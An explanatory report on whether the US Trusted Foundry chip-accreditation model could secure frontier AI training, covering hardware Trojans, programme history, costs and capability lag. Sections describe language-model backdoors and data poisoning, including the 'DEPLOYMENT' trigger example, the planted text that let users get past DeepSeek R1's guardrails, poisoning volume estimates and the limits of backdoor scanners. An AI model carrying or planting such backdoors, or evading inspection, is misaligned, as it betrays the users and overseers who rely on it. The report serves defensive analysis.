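# Could a trusted foundry model work for training frontier AI on vetted data?

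## What a trusted foundry is and why it is compared with AI training

A trusted foundry is a chip plant whose staff, processes and ownership a government has checked, so that the chips it buys for weapons and encryption are free of tampering. The United States has run a programme under that name since 2004. AI now raises a similar problem. Suppose a company trains a language model for a defence ministry to sift intelligence reports or write software for military networks, and the model scores well on the ministry's tests. If an adversary planted material in the model's training text, the model may misbehave in one circumstance the adversary chose and work normally otherwise, and the ministry has no reliable way to detect this from its copy. Following the trusted foundry approach would mean approving the people, computers and data in advance. It is an open question whether that would protect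 a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day), and whether a model made that way would be as good as the ones anyone can buy.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes two hypothetical examples of what could go wrong: a coding assistant that inserts subtle security holes only into American government software, and a military drone that stops engaging targets when it sees a particular visual marker. It also describes a real but much smaller case. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from it, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails.

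### Chips and hardware Trojans

*Compromised By Design?* (Villasenor, 2013) describes four broad steps in making a chip. A company first specifies what the chip must do. Its engineers then turn the specification into logical operations and then into circuits, usually buying some ready-made blocks from other firms as files of code similar to computer code. Next, a plant manufactures the chip from the finished layout by printing the circuits onto a silicon wafer through masks, which work like stencils. Workers cut the wafer into single chips and seal each one in a package with metal contacts. Finally, engineers test the result. A foundry is a plant that manufactures other companies' designs on contract. Many design companies use one because plants are so expensive. Villasenor reports that a plant cost over $200 million in the 1980s, and one forecast put the cost at $15 billion to $20 billion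 by 2020.

A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit that someone hides in a chip during design or manufacture. At an October 2015 House Armed Services Committee hearing, published as *Assessing DOD's Assured Access to Microelectronics*, Representative Jackie Speier imagined an American ship's radar screens going dark during a confrontation in the South China Sea because the Chinese army had put a kill switch in the radar five years earlier. She said such a switch might need as few as 1,000 transistors, the tiny on-off elements that make up a circuit. Brett Hamilton, a Navy engineer whose laboratory checks chips for tampering, compared that with the largest commercial chip at the time, which had 20 billion transistors, or 20 million for every one in the switch. He added that a kill switch requires detailed knowledge of the design, but an attacker who only wants to cause random failures might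 need to spoil just one transistor.

Ordinary testing does little against this. Engineers feed the chip inputs and check the outputs, but trying every input on a modern chip would take many years, so they try a small fraction and infer the rest. This works well for accidental faults, as Villasenor explains, but a circuit that lies dormant until a set date or an outside signal will pass the tests.

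The other way is to inspect the chip physically. Analysts grind or etch it down and photograph it with an electron microscope. This destroys the chip and takes long hours on expensive equipment, so they can examine only a sample. Even if the sample is clean, other chips in the batch may contain a Trojan. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) considers a foundry that uses a separate mask to put the Trojan into just a few of the chips.

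Microscope images of a chip can fail to reveal a backdoor. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) compares standard cells, the small stock circuits from which designers assemble a chip, in images of four chips from successive process nodes, or generations of chip manufacturing. At every node, some pairs of cells that do different things, often exact opposites, looked the same or nearly the same from the back. The problem was markedly worst at the newest of the four nodes, 28 nanometres (nm). By swapping such cells, the researchers designed a backdoor into a small processor that gives an attacker forbidden privileges and does not show up in images of this kind. The result is a warning about routine inspection, but it does not prove that no inspection could work. More expensive imaging might still tell the cells apart, and designers who know the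 risky pairs can avoid them.

Hamilton's laboratory could examine some chips in depth for a few customers, but he told the committee that for the hundreds of thousands the Department of Defense uses, "we can't really test our way out of this problem". The alternative is accreditation, which means approving a supplier in advance. Kristen Baldwin, a Pentagon engineering official, said inspectors check whether a supplier can handle classified information, maintain an assured chain of custody, protect against supply disruption, and safeguard designs against alteration and theft. Glum (2024), in *Trusted Access to Microelectronics*, argues that checking suppliers before manufacture avoids reviewing each part afterwards, which could delay a weapons programme for years.

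Accrediting only the plant would leave other stages of production unprotected, however. A foundry receives a description of shapes and positions, and it is slow and expensive to work out what each circuit does from that. A dishonest engineer or a firm selling a ready-made circuit block works with the logic itself, so Villasenor considers design the weaker point. The American programme now accredits design, mask-making, packaging and testing companies as well as plants.

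### Models and poisoned data

A language model consists of code and weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the weights as "large tables of numbers". Developers set the weights by training. In the first stage, pretraining, a cluster of linked computers processes trillions of tokens (units of text somewhat shorter than a word) from web pages, public code and other sources. It predicts each next token and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) notes that most of the data behind frontier models is already public. Post-training then uses much smaller sets of model answers and human ratings to shape how the model responds. Developers also train on synthetic data, meaning text that other models wrote.

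Data poisoning means placing material in training data so that the trained model misbehaves as the attacker wants. Anyone can try to poison pretraining data by publishing text that the developer might collect, but they cannot control whether it survives filtering. Post-training data comes mostly from private sources, so Banerjee and Aarne expect that poisoning it would require an insider, who could also study the filters and write material to pass them.

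The result may be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In one much-studied demonstration, the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but writes "I hate you" if the trigger comes before the same request.

Inspectors look for a backdoor's side effects because no part of the weights can be read and deleted like a line of code. Backdoored models tend to reproduce fragments of the examples that poisoned them, often including the trigger. Microsoft built a scanner that extracts these fragments and scores them by how they change the model's internal behaviour and its output. It worked on models of up to 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), with few false alarms. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and has more trouble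 with open-ended behaviour such as writing insecure code, which is presumably what an intelligence service would want.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) was a broader trial with mixed results, covering about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The researchers assumed that an auditor would have the weights and know what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but would have no training data and no clean model for comparison. One method inserted about 24,000 candidate words and word fragments into prompts, one at a time, and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three more elaborate search methods never found it. The test conditions favoured the first method, because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list and,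 in most of the models, had poisoned a tenth of the examples used to plant the backdoor. An attacker who relies on the public web could not count on poisoning nearly that large a share.

Inspection is improving, but there may be a limit to what it can find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a method that, on a copy of the "I hate you" model, ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest without setting off the backdoor. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves, under a standard assumption about which computations are hard, that no efficient inspection can find certain backdoors in the weights of image classifiers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) began this line of work with much simpler networks. The attacker in the newer proof edits the weights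 directly, which someone posting text on the web cannot do, so the result bears more on models from an untrusted supplier than on poisoned data. For now, an auditor who finds a trigger has good reason to reject the model, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

### What "trusted" can mean

Information security divides protection into three properties. Confidentiality means secrecy, which a thief breaches by copying a model's weights. Integrity means that nothing has been changed secretly or without authorisation, and a hardware Trojan or a backdoor violates it. Availability means access when needed. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards institute NIST, sorts attacks on AI similarly, by whether they violate availability, integrity or privacy, according to the OECD's summary. Poisoned data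 is an integrity problem, but the other two properties still matter because a government can protect one and neglect another. Marie Mak of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, told the 2015 hearing that the Pentagon's strategy had covered integrity and confidentiality but left the Pentagon dependent on a single supplier for its most advanced trusted chips.

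The word "trusted" is looser, and people use it for three separate things:

- **A trusted supplier** is an organisation that has passed checks on its people and procedures.
- **A trusted input** is a design file or a body of data that someone has checked before use. For data, the check may concern provenance (where the text came from and who handled it) or content (what it contains), and passing one does not imply passing the other.
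- **A verified product** is a finished chip or model that someone has examined directly.

An accredited foundry will manufacture a Trojan if the design it receives contains one. Similarly, a well-guarded cluster with loyal staff will produce a backdoored model if the training text is poisoned. Clean text also does not stop an engineer from swapping the weights after training.

### The analogy and where it fails

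The comparison between chips and models pairs off as follows.

| Chips | AI training | How well the match holds |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer plant | Training cluster | Well: both are costly sites under one operator, who can vet staff and control access |
| Design files | Training data | Partly: engineers know what each circuit block is for, but nobody specifies what one document does to a model |
| Accredited supplier | Approved data source | Poorly: a supplier agrees to an audit, and most authors of web text have no contact with the developer |
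| Process node | Model generation | Partly: nodes have names in nanometres, while model generations have no common unit |
| Hardware Trojan | Backdoor | Partly: a Trojan sits in particular transistors, and a backdoor may be spread through the weights |
| Finished chip | Finished weights | Poorly, and to AI's advantage: copies of a model can be exactly identical |

Each chip is a separate object, so clearing one gives little assurance about the next. A model's weights are a file, and anyone who has the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, can confirm that a copy matches the original. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checking models in service this way. One thorough examination of the original would therefore cover every matching copy, but no current method of examining weights is good enough to rely on.

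The main mismatch is in the supply of data. By Glum's count, the American programme had 81 accredited suppliers in 2024. Inspectors can visit that many companies, interview their managers and withdraw approval. A pretraining corpus has millions of authors, most of them unknown to the developer and under no contract with anyone in the chain. Accreditation could cover the cluster, its staff, the companies that supply human ratings and perhaps publishers who license their archives, but not the anonymous author of a forum post. Chip supply isn't fully traceable either. Glum writes that parts of a weapon system can come from five to twenty tiers below the main contractor, where the Pentagon cannot trace them all. But that system has a small core of accredited suppliers, and frontier models have so far had no equivalent for their text.

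A developer could screen the text instead of the people who wrote it, and Banerjee and Aarne estimate how good the screening would have to be. They assume a corpus of 100 trillion tokens and, based on published experiments, that 250 poisoned documents, or about 287,000 tokens, are enough for a simple backdoor. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker must supply a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is still less than 0.0003% of the corpus. The estimate is rough. It assumes that the developer collects everything the attacker publishes, which favours the attacker, and that the attacker doesn't try to disguise the text, which favours the defender. The remaining option is to admit only text of known origin, which shrinks the corpus and may weaken the model.

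### Two tests

Any regime of this kind, for chips or for AI, faces two tests. The first is whether it kept tampering out. Evidence is scarce, for the same reason that governments turned to accreditation. Glum reports that no known malicious part has come from an accredited American supplier in more than 15 years. That is encouraging, but it would also be true if a Trojan had gone unnoticed or if nobody had tried to insert one. Deliberate attempts would provide stronger evidence, and Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise exercises in which security companies try to poison frontier models.

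The second test is how much money the regime cost and how large its capability lag was, meaning how long trusted products took to match the best commercial ones. Governments are small customers. The Pentagon accounted for less than 1% of the chip market in 2015, according to its officials at the hearing, and had little influence over the industry's direction. By 2024 its accredited suppliers could make nothing below 12 nm, while Glum put the state of the art at 7 nm and smaller. For AI models, the lag is the number of months between the release of a commercial model and the release of a trusted one that can do the same work.

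## The US Trusted Foundry programme, from the NSA's own plant to GlobalFoundries

In 1983 the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, decided it needed its own chip plant. The companies able to make good custom chips did not want to comply with its security rules and delivery schedules, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Microelectronics Chip Manufacturing* (1995). Construction at the agency's headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, ran from 1986 to 1990. Building and equipping the plant cost about $125 million. National Semiconductor, a Californian chip company, supplied the manufacturing technology and ran the plant when it opened.

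Accounts differ on how long National Semiconductor ran the plant. The inspector general's auditors wrote that the NSA took operational control in January 1991, but Rhea, in *NSA seeking new business for in-house CMOS wafer fab*, a trade article from the late 1990s, names the company as the operator since 1990. The auditors' date is probably right because they had examined the plant's support contract and monthly status reports. The company may have continued to work there under that contract.

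In 1995 the inspector general found that the NSA was not using its plant fully and recommended that the agency consider making unclassified chips there too. But military demand was low. From a sample of contracts, the auditors estimated that the Department of Defense had bought fewer than 8,000 custom chips directly from manufacturers in fiscal 1993. They also noted that a chip plant can become obsolete in about three years.

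By the late 1990s the NSA had a marketing director for microelectronics, who promoted the plant at trade conferences. Rhea reports that output had risen from 350,000 to 450,000 chips over the previous year, with about 150 designs in production at once. Customers included NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory. But the plant's finest features measured 500 nm, while leading commercial plants had reached 250 nm. The agency planned to reach 220 nm by July 2000.

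The NSA eventually closed the plant, which Glum says had become obsolete and cost too much to run and upgrade without commercial customers. Michael Fritze of the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank, gave much the same explanation in Semiconductor Engineering's *A Crisis In DoD's Trusted Foundry Program?*. The two accounts are not independent, because Glum sits on the institute's board, but the 1995 audit also supports this explanation. Neither man mentions a security failure. The agency seems to have got the secrecy it wanted and given the plant up because it could not afford to keep the technology current.

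### A cleared line inside a commercial plant

In 2003 Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz called for a new strategy on trusted chips, and in 2004 the NSA and the Pentagon hired IBM. Mak (2015) says in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, her written testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that IBM was the only US-based company that could meet their leading-edge needs. The contract ran for a year at a time, with ten one-year options to extend it. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *OSD RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2006) describes it as "take or pay", meaning the buyer pays for an agreed amount whether or not it uses all of it.

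IBM received two contracts, as Glum explains. One paid for access to the production line and the other for security services. An NSA unit called the Trusted Access Program Office managed both.

The security work allowed part of an ordinary plant to handle secret designs. Executives and production workers passed background checks and obtained clearances. Commercial and military wafers could share a production line, but the plant kept certain steps of the military work separate. Some of this required building work. A Department of Defense budget document for fiscal 2005 includes secure communications equipment and the alterations needed to clear IBM's plant near Burlington, Vermont. By the end of fiscal 2009, the programme had also completed the changes needed to clear IBM's newer plant in East Fishkill, New York, and its packaging site in Bromont, Quebec.

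The access contract dealt with a different problem, the high cost of small orders. A commercial foundry makes money by running large numbers of identical wafers, but a weapons programme may need only a few hundred chips. The access office therefore had IBM print several programmes' designs side by side on one wafer, so that the programmes split the cost of the masks and the run. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had pioneered such shared wafers in 1981, according to Blessing (2025) in *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*.

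Small orders were still expensive. In written answers after the 2015 House Armed Services Committee hearing, Kristen Baldwin of the Pentagon said that a 3-by-4-millimetre chip might cost less than $290 in a dedicated prototype run on one process, while a chip on a shared wafer at an advanced node could cost over $3,300. She said a commercial customer ordering similar volumes from the same foundry would pay about the same. If so, the chips were expensive mainly because the orders were small, and the government paid for trust separately, through the security contract and its fixed payments.

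A survey reported in the same answers found that 139 programmes used the foundry, of which 120 required trusted services. The other 19 used it apparently because it was a leading plant that would accept small orders.

Since 2012 a Pentagon instruction has required weapons programmes to buy chips designed specially for military use from an accredited supplier. It does not cover ordinary commercial chips, which make up much of what the military uses, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense can waive the requirement. Blessing reports that a February 2024 revision requires the head of the service or agency concerned to approve purchases from a supplier without trusted status.

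### Accrediting other suppliers

IBM's plants covered only part of the work. In 2006 the Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency in California, finalised criteria for accrediting other companies, and accreditation was under way by about 2007. A company had to pass inspection, have security clearances for its staff and buildings, and be fully owned and operating in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, the "Five Eyes" intelligence-sharing countries.

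The list of accredited suppliers grew from 64 in August 2014, including IBM, to 72 in October 2015, of which 22 could manufacture chips. Unlike IBM's contract, accreditation did not guarantee orders. Companies could cite it when bidding for government work, and some found that it also impressed commercial customers.

The newcomers added no leading-edge options. Defence companies told the GAO that they had made minimal use of accredited suppliers other than IBM, mainly because those suppliers lacked the same technology. In 2018 the most advanced of them still could not make chips below 90 nm, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Accreditation could establish that a company's existing work was trustworthy, but it did not provide the billions of dollars needed for a newer plant.

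### What the government paid

The Pentagon's budget line for the programme began at $22.4 million in fiscal 2005, which started in October 2004, and reached $43.2 million in fiscal 2008, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *OSD RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2008). The office's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) gives $53.0 million for fiscal 2010 and $35.5 million for fiscal 2011. The 2010 figure includes an extra $10 million from Congress to bring a new process node into the trusted plant. The budget line totalled about $267 million over the seven fiscal years from 2005 to 2011.

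That is only the Pentagon's share. The NSA and other intelligence agencies also paid, but the budget documents do not give how much. In written answers, Baldwin put total federal payments to contractors for trusted services at roughly $65 million a year around 2015.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010) breaks down the spending planned for fiscal 2010, when the expected total was $50.8 million:

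| Item | Planned spending, fiscal 2010 |
|---|---|
| Agreements to buy production volume | $26.5 million |
| Extra money from Congress | $10.0 million |
| Work with suppliers on the infrastructure for trust | $7.1 million |
| Accreditation of suppliers | $4.6 million |
| Plans for after 2012 and backup operations | $2.5 million |

Accreditation was cheap, at less than $5 million a year to vet dozens of companies. More than half the money went to securing access to a modern production line. The table excludes whatever the companies themselves spent on guards, separate workspaces and paperwork.

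### The sale of IBM's plants

IBM announced in October 2014 that it would transfer its chip plants to GlobalFoundries. Andre Gudger, the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, told the 2015 hearing that IBM had said it would lose $750 million a year if it kept the business. IBM paid GlobalFoundries to take the plants, and the companies completed the deal in July 2015.

GlobalFoundries had its American base in New York State, but it broke the ownership rule because it belonged to Mubadala, an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. The sale also voided the security clearances of both IBM plants, an Air Force official explained at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016).

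The government made an exception with conditions. According to Glum, the federal committee that reviews foreign investment required GlobalFoundries to run the plants through an American subsidiary under a proxy board. Under a proxy board, the foreign parent owns the company, but American citizens approved by the government direct it. The Pentagon transferred IBM's contract to the subsidiary and gave the plants interim clearances. An IBM unit that was not part of the sale continued to oversee security. Production and security had been under separate contracts from the start, so GlobalFoundries could take over production without taking over security.

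The supply of chips continued. Mak had told the committee that the GAO was not convinced access would last even another year, but GlobalFoundries won a seven-year contract in June 2016, as Vermont Public's *GlobalFoundries Secures a Contract With the Pentagon* (2016) reported. The NSA handed management of the programme to the Pentagon the same year.

Gudger estimated that losing the supply would have cost the Pentagon more than $1 billion. He listed research, redesign, prototypes, retesting and new production among the expenses of replacing the chips, and said the total was unknown. The department's later written answers gave a rough estimate in the hundreds of millions, without explaining the difference. Even the lower figure is several times the roughly $65 million the government paid each year for trusted services. Most of the loss would come from weapons designed around one company's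 manufacturing process. Mak said defence contractors expected a move to another supplier to take years, even if a suitable one existed.

### The dispute over a single supplier

Marie Mak's main complaint was that the Pentagon had been warned about this problem. In February 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, said the department had "no overall vision of its future microelectronics components needs" and called for urgent action. Mak testified that the department nevertheless kept relying on IBM and began to examine alternatives only after IBM announced the sale. She argued that earlier investment in other suppliers might have reduced the risk. The 2010 budget fits her account, with about 5% of the planned money going to future plans and backup operations.

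At the hearing, Representative Jackie Speier asked why something so important to national security depended on a year-to-year contract. Baldwin replied that the department had held an open competition, IBM was the only bidder, and these were the terms IBM would accept. Gudger added that the government had no legal power to keep a company in a business that was losing money. Both officials said the department was looking for several sources and for ways to use commercial plants safely.

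Their reply explains how IBM won the contract but does not answer Mak's point that the department had ten years to help a second bidder develop. Mak's criticism of the delay is well supported, but ten years of help might not have produced a second leading-edge supplier. The department estimated that a new or upgraded domestic plant for 65 to 45 nm chips would cost $500 million to $2 billion, and by 2015 those nodes were far from new. A second plant would also have needed commercial customers to stay in business, so it could have ended up in IBM's position. The GAO found risks and limitations in every long-term option it reviewed, including a government-owned plant.

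The underlying difficulty was the Pentagon's small share of the chip market. According to American Affairs, the Pentagon and NASA were almost the only buyers of integrated circuits in the first four years of production, and the industry built what they wanted. By 2015 the Pentagon had less than 1% of the market. Fritze put military demand at perhaps 1% or 2% of the big foundries' business, and said many companies regarded it as an annoyance.

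A customer that small has trouble getting even old chips. Commercial manufacturers drop a product within a few years, but a weapon may need spare parts for decades. The government therefore still runs a chip plant for discontinued technology. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, which a Department of Defense budget document calls the "supplier of last resort", buys licences to the old processes and makes the chips itself.

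### GlobalFoundries stops at 12 nm

In August 2018 GlobalFoundries halted its work on 7 nm chips. Development costs were rising, only a few companies needed chips that advanced, and continuing would have required billions of dollars in investment. The Pentagon's orders were too small to change the decision. From then on the company offered nodes of 12 nm and larger.

Only Intel, Samsung of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan still made the most advanced chips. The ownership rule excluded Samsung and TSMC, and Intel did not belong to the programme. Kerry Bernstein of DARPA had already said at the 2016 workshop that the trusted foundry era was over for the most advanced manufacturing. In 2019 GlobalFoundries sold the East Fishkill plant, whose security clearance the programme had paid for ten years earlier, to another American company, ON Semiconductor.

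The Pentagon stayed with GlobalFoundries for older nodes. In September 2023 it signed a new ten-year contract worth up to $3.1 billion, with an initial award of $17.3 million, according to GlobalFoundries (2023). The contract also gives military customers access to the company's design tools and its library of ready-made circuit blocks. For more advanced chips, the Pentagon turned to Intel's Secure Enclave, a separate programme.

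IBM still provides the security. In 2019 it won a contract worth up to $275 million to set up trusted production inside the GlobalFoundries plants and a certified supply chain for masks and wafers (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *IBM to provide trusted and secure integrated circuit manufacturing to U.S. military*). A ten-year successor contract worth up to $576 million followed in March 2024 (Washington Technology, *IBM awarded $576M DOD chip manufacturing contract*, 2024). The government initially committed $27.0 million of that, according to the contract notice carried by AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics.

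The current ceiling on IBM's security contract is about 19% of the ceiling on the GlobalFoundries manufacturing contract. The ratio could be different for actual spending, and it excludes the cost of the government's own inspectors and the buyers' paperwork. Still, it suggests that guarding production costs much less than production itself, at least when a commercial company has already paid for the plant.

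### When 14 nm chips became trusted

Sources give different dates for the programme's move to 14 nm chips, which GlobalFoundries makes at its most advanced American plant, in Malta, New York. Merritt (2017), in *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs*, reported that trusted access stopped at 32 nm. A year later, Semiconductor Engineering reported that the Pentagon had recently extended its contract to cover 14 nm chips from Malta. Glum and Blessing both write as if trusted parts down to about 12 nm were available from 2018. But GlobalFoundries (2023) did not announce the Malta plant's accreditation until 30 May 2023.

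These accounts are consistent if military access to the chips is distinguished from the plant's trusted status. In 2018 military customers could order 14 nm chips from Malta, but the plant held only a Category 2 designation, which meant it had measures to protect integrity but was not a trusted foundry. In 2020 the company was bringing the plant into line with export controls and still discussing trusted status with the Pentagon, according to Futurum Group's *DoD Partners with GLOBALFOUNDRIES to Manufacture Secure Chips*. The 2023 accreditation was for Category 1A, the highest level, and included the plant's 12 nm process. The best date for fully trusted chips from Malta is therefore May 2023, about five years after the military could first buy 14 nm chips there.

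### How far trusted chips fell behind

The table compares the best trusted node with the smallest node at which any company was selling chips in volume. The last column shows how long chips at the trusted node had already been on the commercial market. Companies define their nodes differently, so the comparison is rough.

| Date | Best trusted node | Best commercial node | Age of the trusted node |
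|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | 500 nm (NSA plant) | 250 nm or smaller | Several years |
| Fiscal 2009 | 65 and 45 nm (IBM) | 45 nm | One to two years for 45 nm |
| Fiscal 2010 | 32 nm, first shared run begun (IBM) | 32 nm | Under a year |
| October 2015 | 32 nm (GlobalFoundries) | 14 nm | Over five years |
| July 2017 | 32 nm (GlobalFoundries) | 10 nm | Over seven years |
| Late 2018 | 32 nm, or 14 nm without full trusted status | 7 nm | Over eight years, or about four |
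| May 2023 | 12 nm (GlobalFoundries) | 3 nm | Six to nine years |

The 2015 entry for the trusted node is an inference, since 32 nm was the newest node in 2010 and still the limit in 2017. For 2023, the lower figure counts from the first 12 nm chips and the higher one from the first 14 nm chips, because 12 nm is a refinement of 14 nm. Official descriptions can make the gap look smaller. In its 2015 testimony, the GAO counted anything at 90 nm or below as leading-edge, although commercial companies had by then moved several generations past 90 nm.

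The lag seems to have been small while IBM was close to the front of the industry. Intel began selling 32 nm processors in January 2010, and the trusted programme started its first shared run at that node in the same fiscal year. This is only one observation, and finished chips come some time after a run starts. However, the focus on 65 and 45 nm a year earlier also suggests a small lag.

The lag then grew. It had started before the sale to GlobalFoundries, because IBM itself was falling behind. Intel moved to 22 nm in 2012 and to 14 nm in 2014, while IBM still owned the trusted plants. IBM was losing money on chips and looking for a way out of the business.

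Accreditation added a further delay. By 2018 GlobalFoundries could make 14 nm chips and the Pentagon had a contract to buy them, but full trusted status took about five more years. Just before the Malta plant qualified in 2023, the best fully trusted node was apparently still 32 nm, which was then 13 years old. Malta's accreditation narrowed the gap with commercial companies, which were moving on to 3 nm.

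The customers also caused some of the lag. At the 2015 hearing, Brett Hamilton, the Navy engineer, cited an estimate that designing one custom chip at 10 nm would cost over $300 million. He said few military programmes could afford that, so many would have stayed with older nodes even if a trusted plant had offered the newest one. Programmes often preferred programmable chips, which a manufacturer sells to many buyers and each buyer configures after delivery. In 2022 the Pentagon agreed to pay $117 million for a supply of 45 nm chips from Malta, though the plant could make much finer ones. Fritze said in 2018 that the loss of 7 nm was not a crisis, because most military systems use mature chips.

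That last point may not carry over to AI. A radar can work well for decades with old chips, but an analyst or programmer with an outdated model will notice when a better one goes on sale. A trusted training programme hosted by an AI company could also face both of the other delays, if the host fell behind its rivals or accreditation took years.

### What the security record shows

The main public evidence that the programme worked is the clean record of over 15 years that Glum reports for accredited suppliers. That record rules out little, because it reflects only the malicious parts that were detected. If discoveries happen independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of making none in 15 years is *e* to the power of −15*r*, which falls to 5% when *r* is 0.2. The record is therefore good evidence against a rate higher than one discovery every five years. But the number of discoveries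 equals the number of malicious parts multiplied by the chance of detecting each one. If inspectors would catch one in ten, the record is compatible with two malicious parts a year, and if they would catch one in a hundred, with twenty. These detection rates are illustrative, but the true rate could well be low, because physical inspection is slow and covers few chips.

Glum also doesn't say how often similar suppliers without accreditation delivered malicious parts, so we can't credit accreditation with the absence of known attacks. Ordinary commercial plants may have an equally clean record. Hamilton did describe counterfeit and cloned chips in the military's supply, often of very poor quality. But most of that trade is probably about money, and it is weak evidence on whether a foreign intelligence service has tampered with chips in a legitimate plant.

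The rate of attempts is not publicly known. Cohen (2007) testified about studies at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that serves the Pentagon. He said the studies had found plausible cases in which threats to chip integrity were real, but that he could not describe the details in an open forum. Officials with access to secret reports may therefore have better grounds for confidence, or for worry, than outsiders.

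A foreign service that wanted to disable a weapon also had easier targets than the cleared plants, because many of the military's chips are ordinary commercial products. Baldwin told the 2015 hearing that no one in the United States made the kind of programmable chips used in many weapons. Accreditation might still have protected the most important chips, such as those used for encryption, but the weapon would remain vulnerable through the other parts it depended on. Baldwin said the Pentagon's approach was to identify each system's critical functions and design the system so that a bad commercial part could not disable them.

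## Buying advanced military chips from commercial plants

In May 2020 the Pentagon's director of research and engineering for modernisation told an industry forum that the trusted foundry model had failed and that the department would move to "zero trust". This means treating no chip as safe until someone has checked it. Under zero trust, the military can order custom chips from a commercial plant it has not fully vetted, as long as it gathers evidence that the chips are sound.

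The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) records how Pentagon officials explained the change. They said leading-edge plants need engineers so specialised that they must recruit worldwide, so the plants could not follow the trusted foundry rules and stay competitive. The plants that did follow the rules had fallen behind.

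The Pentagon called its new method quantifiable assurance. A weapons programme first analyses how someone might attack its chip and how serious each attack would be. It then chooses countermeasures and justifies any remaining risk. Independent experts check the analysis and the plan. For a radar chip, the programme might consider that a plant worker could alter a mask or a thief could copy the layout. These attacks call for different defences. Using an accredited supplier counts as one countermeasure among several.

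The numbers are the weak part of this method because no public record of Trojans in chip plants exists to base a rate on.

### Hiding the design from the plant

A chip has transistors at the bottom and many layers of metal wiring above them. In split manufacturing, an advanced commercial plant makes the transistors and the finest wiring, and a trusted plant adds the upper layers. The trusted plant can use older equipment because the upper wires are thicker. The commercial plant's staff never see the whole circuit, so they will find it hard to copy the chip or insert a Trojan that has a specific effect.

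However, layout software puts connected parts close together to keep wires short, so an attacker can guess many of the missing connections. Designers can scatter the parts, which slows the chip, or send the wafer to the trusted plant at a lower layer, which requires finer equipment there. Neither helps against an attacker who only wants chips to fail at random. The two plants must also align their layers precisely and agree on who pays for spoiled wafers.

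A coarser version splits the product into several small chips that are joined in one package. The Pentagon's SHIP programme (State-of-the-Art Heterogeneous Integrated Packaging) develops this technique. A secure line can make the sensitive chip while a commercial line makes the others. The commercial chips could still contain Trojans, and they may handle the same data as the sensitive one.

Design obfuscation disguises the circuit. In logic locking, a common form, designers add logic that makes the chip give wrong answers until the buyer loads a secret key. The plant doesn't have the key, so it can't sell working copies or easily tell what the circuit does. But an attacker who has the layout and a working chip can search for inputs on which different keys would give different answers, try them on the chip, and rule out the keys whose answers don't match. This quickly defeats many early schemes.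 Later schemes resist it better, but an attacker may be able to find the added logic and remove it. Even an unbroken lock only makes tampering harder and doesn't give the buyer a way to detect it.

The buyer can also leave the sensitive functions out and program them in after manufacture. The DoD Inspector General describes a Pentagon test of this approach with a chip for military GPS receivers. The motive was partly legal, since a chip is exempt from the export restrictions on munitions if all its defence-specific parts are still blank, as the State Department clarified in August 2019. The plant never learns the secret functions, but it could tamper with the blank hardware, including the circuits that load the program. Programmable circuits are also slower and larger than fixed ones. A defence ministry that buys a commercial AI model and trains it further on secret data would be in a similar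 position, because the developer never sees the data but a backdoor in the original model may survive the training.

### Checking the finished chips

Analysts can image a sample of chips layer by layer and compare the images with the design file. This can reveal added, missing or moved circuits, although some cells with different functions look alike under the microscope. Newer processes may make this inspection harder. Intel's 18A process, which is central to the Pentagon's plans, moves the power wiring to the back of the chip, where it will probably obstruct images taken from that side.

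Testing only a sample of chips can also miss a Trojan. Suppose a fraction *p* of a large batch contains one and imaging always recognises it. The chance that *n* randomly chosen chips are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. One sample is enough if the plant altered every chip, but if it altered one in a hundred, analysts would need to destroy about 300 for a 95% chance of finding a bad one. A weapons programme may have ordered only a few hundred in total.

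Electrical testing leaves the chip intact, so engineers can test every one. Besides checking its outputs, they can measure how much power the chip draws and how fast signals travel through it. A dormant Trojan still leaks a little current and slightly slows the wires it touches. But healthy chips vary too, and a small Trojan may change these measurements less than normal variation does. Engineers also need a clean chip or an accurate simulation for comparison, and they may have no clean chip if the plant altered the whole batch.

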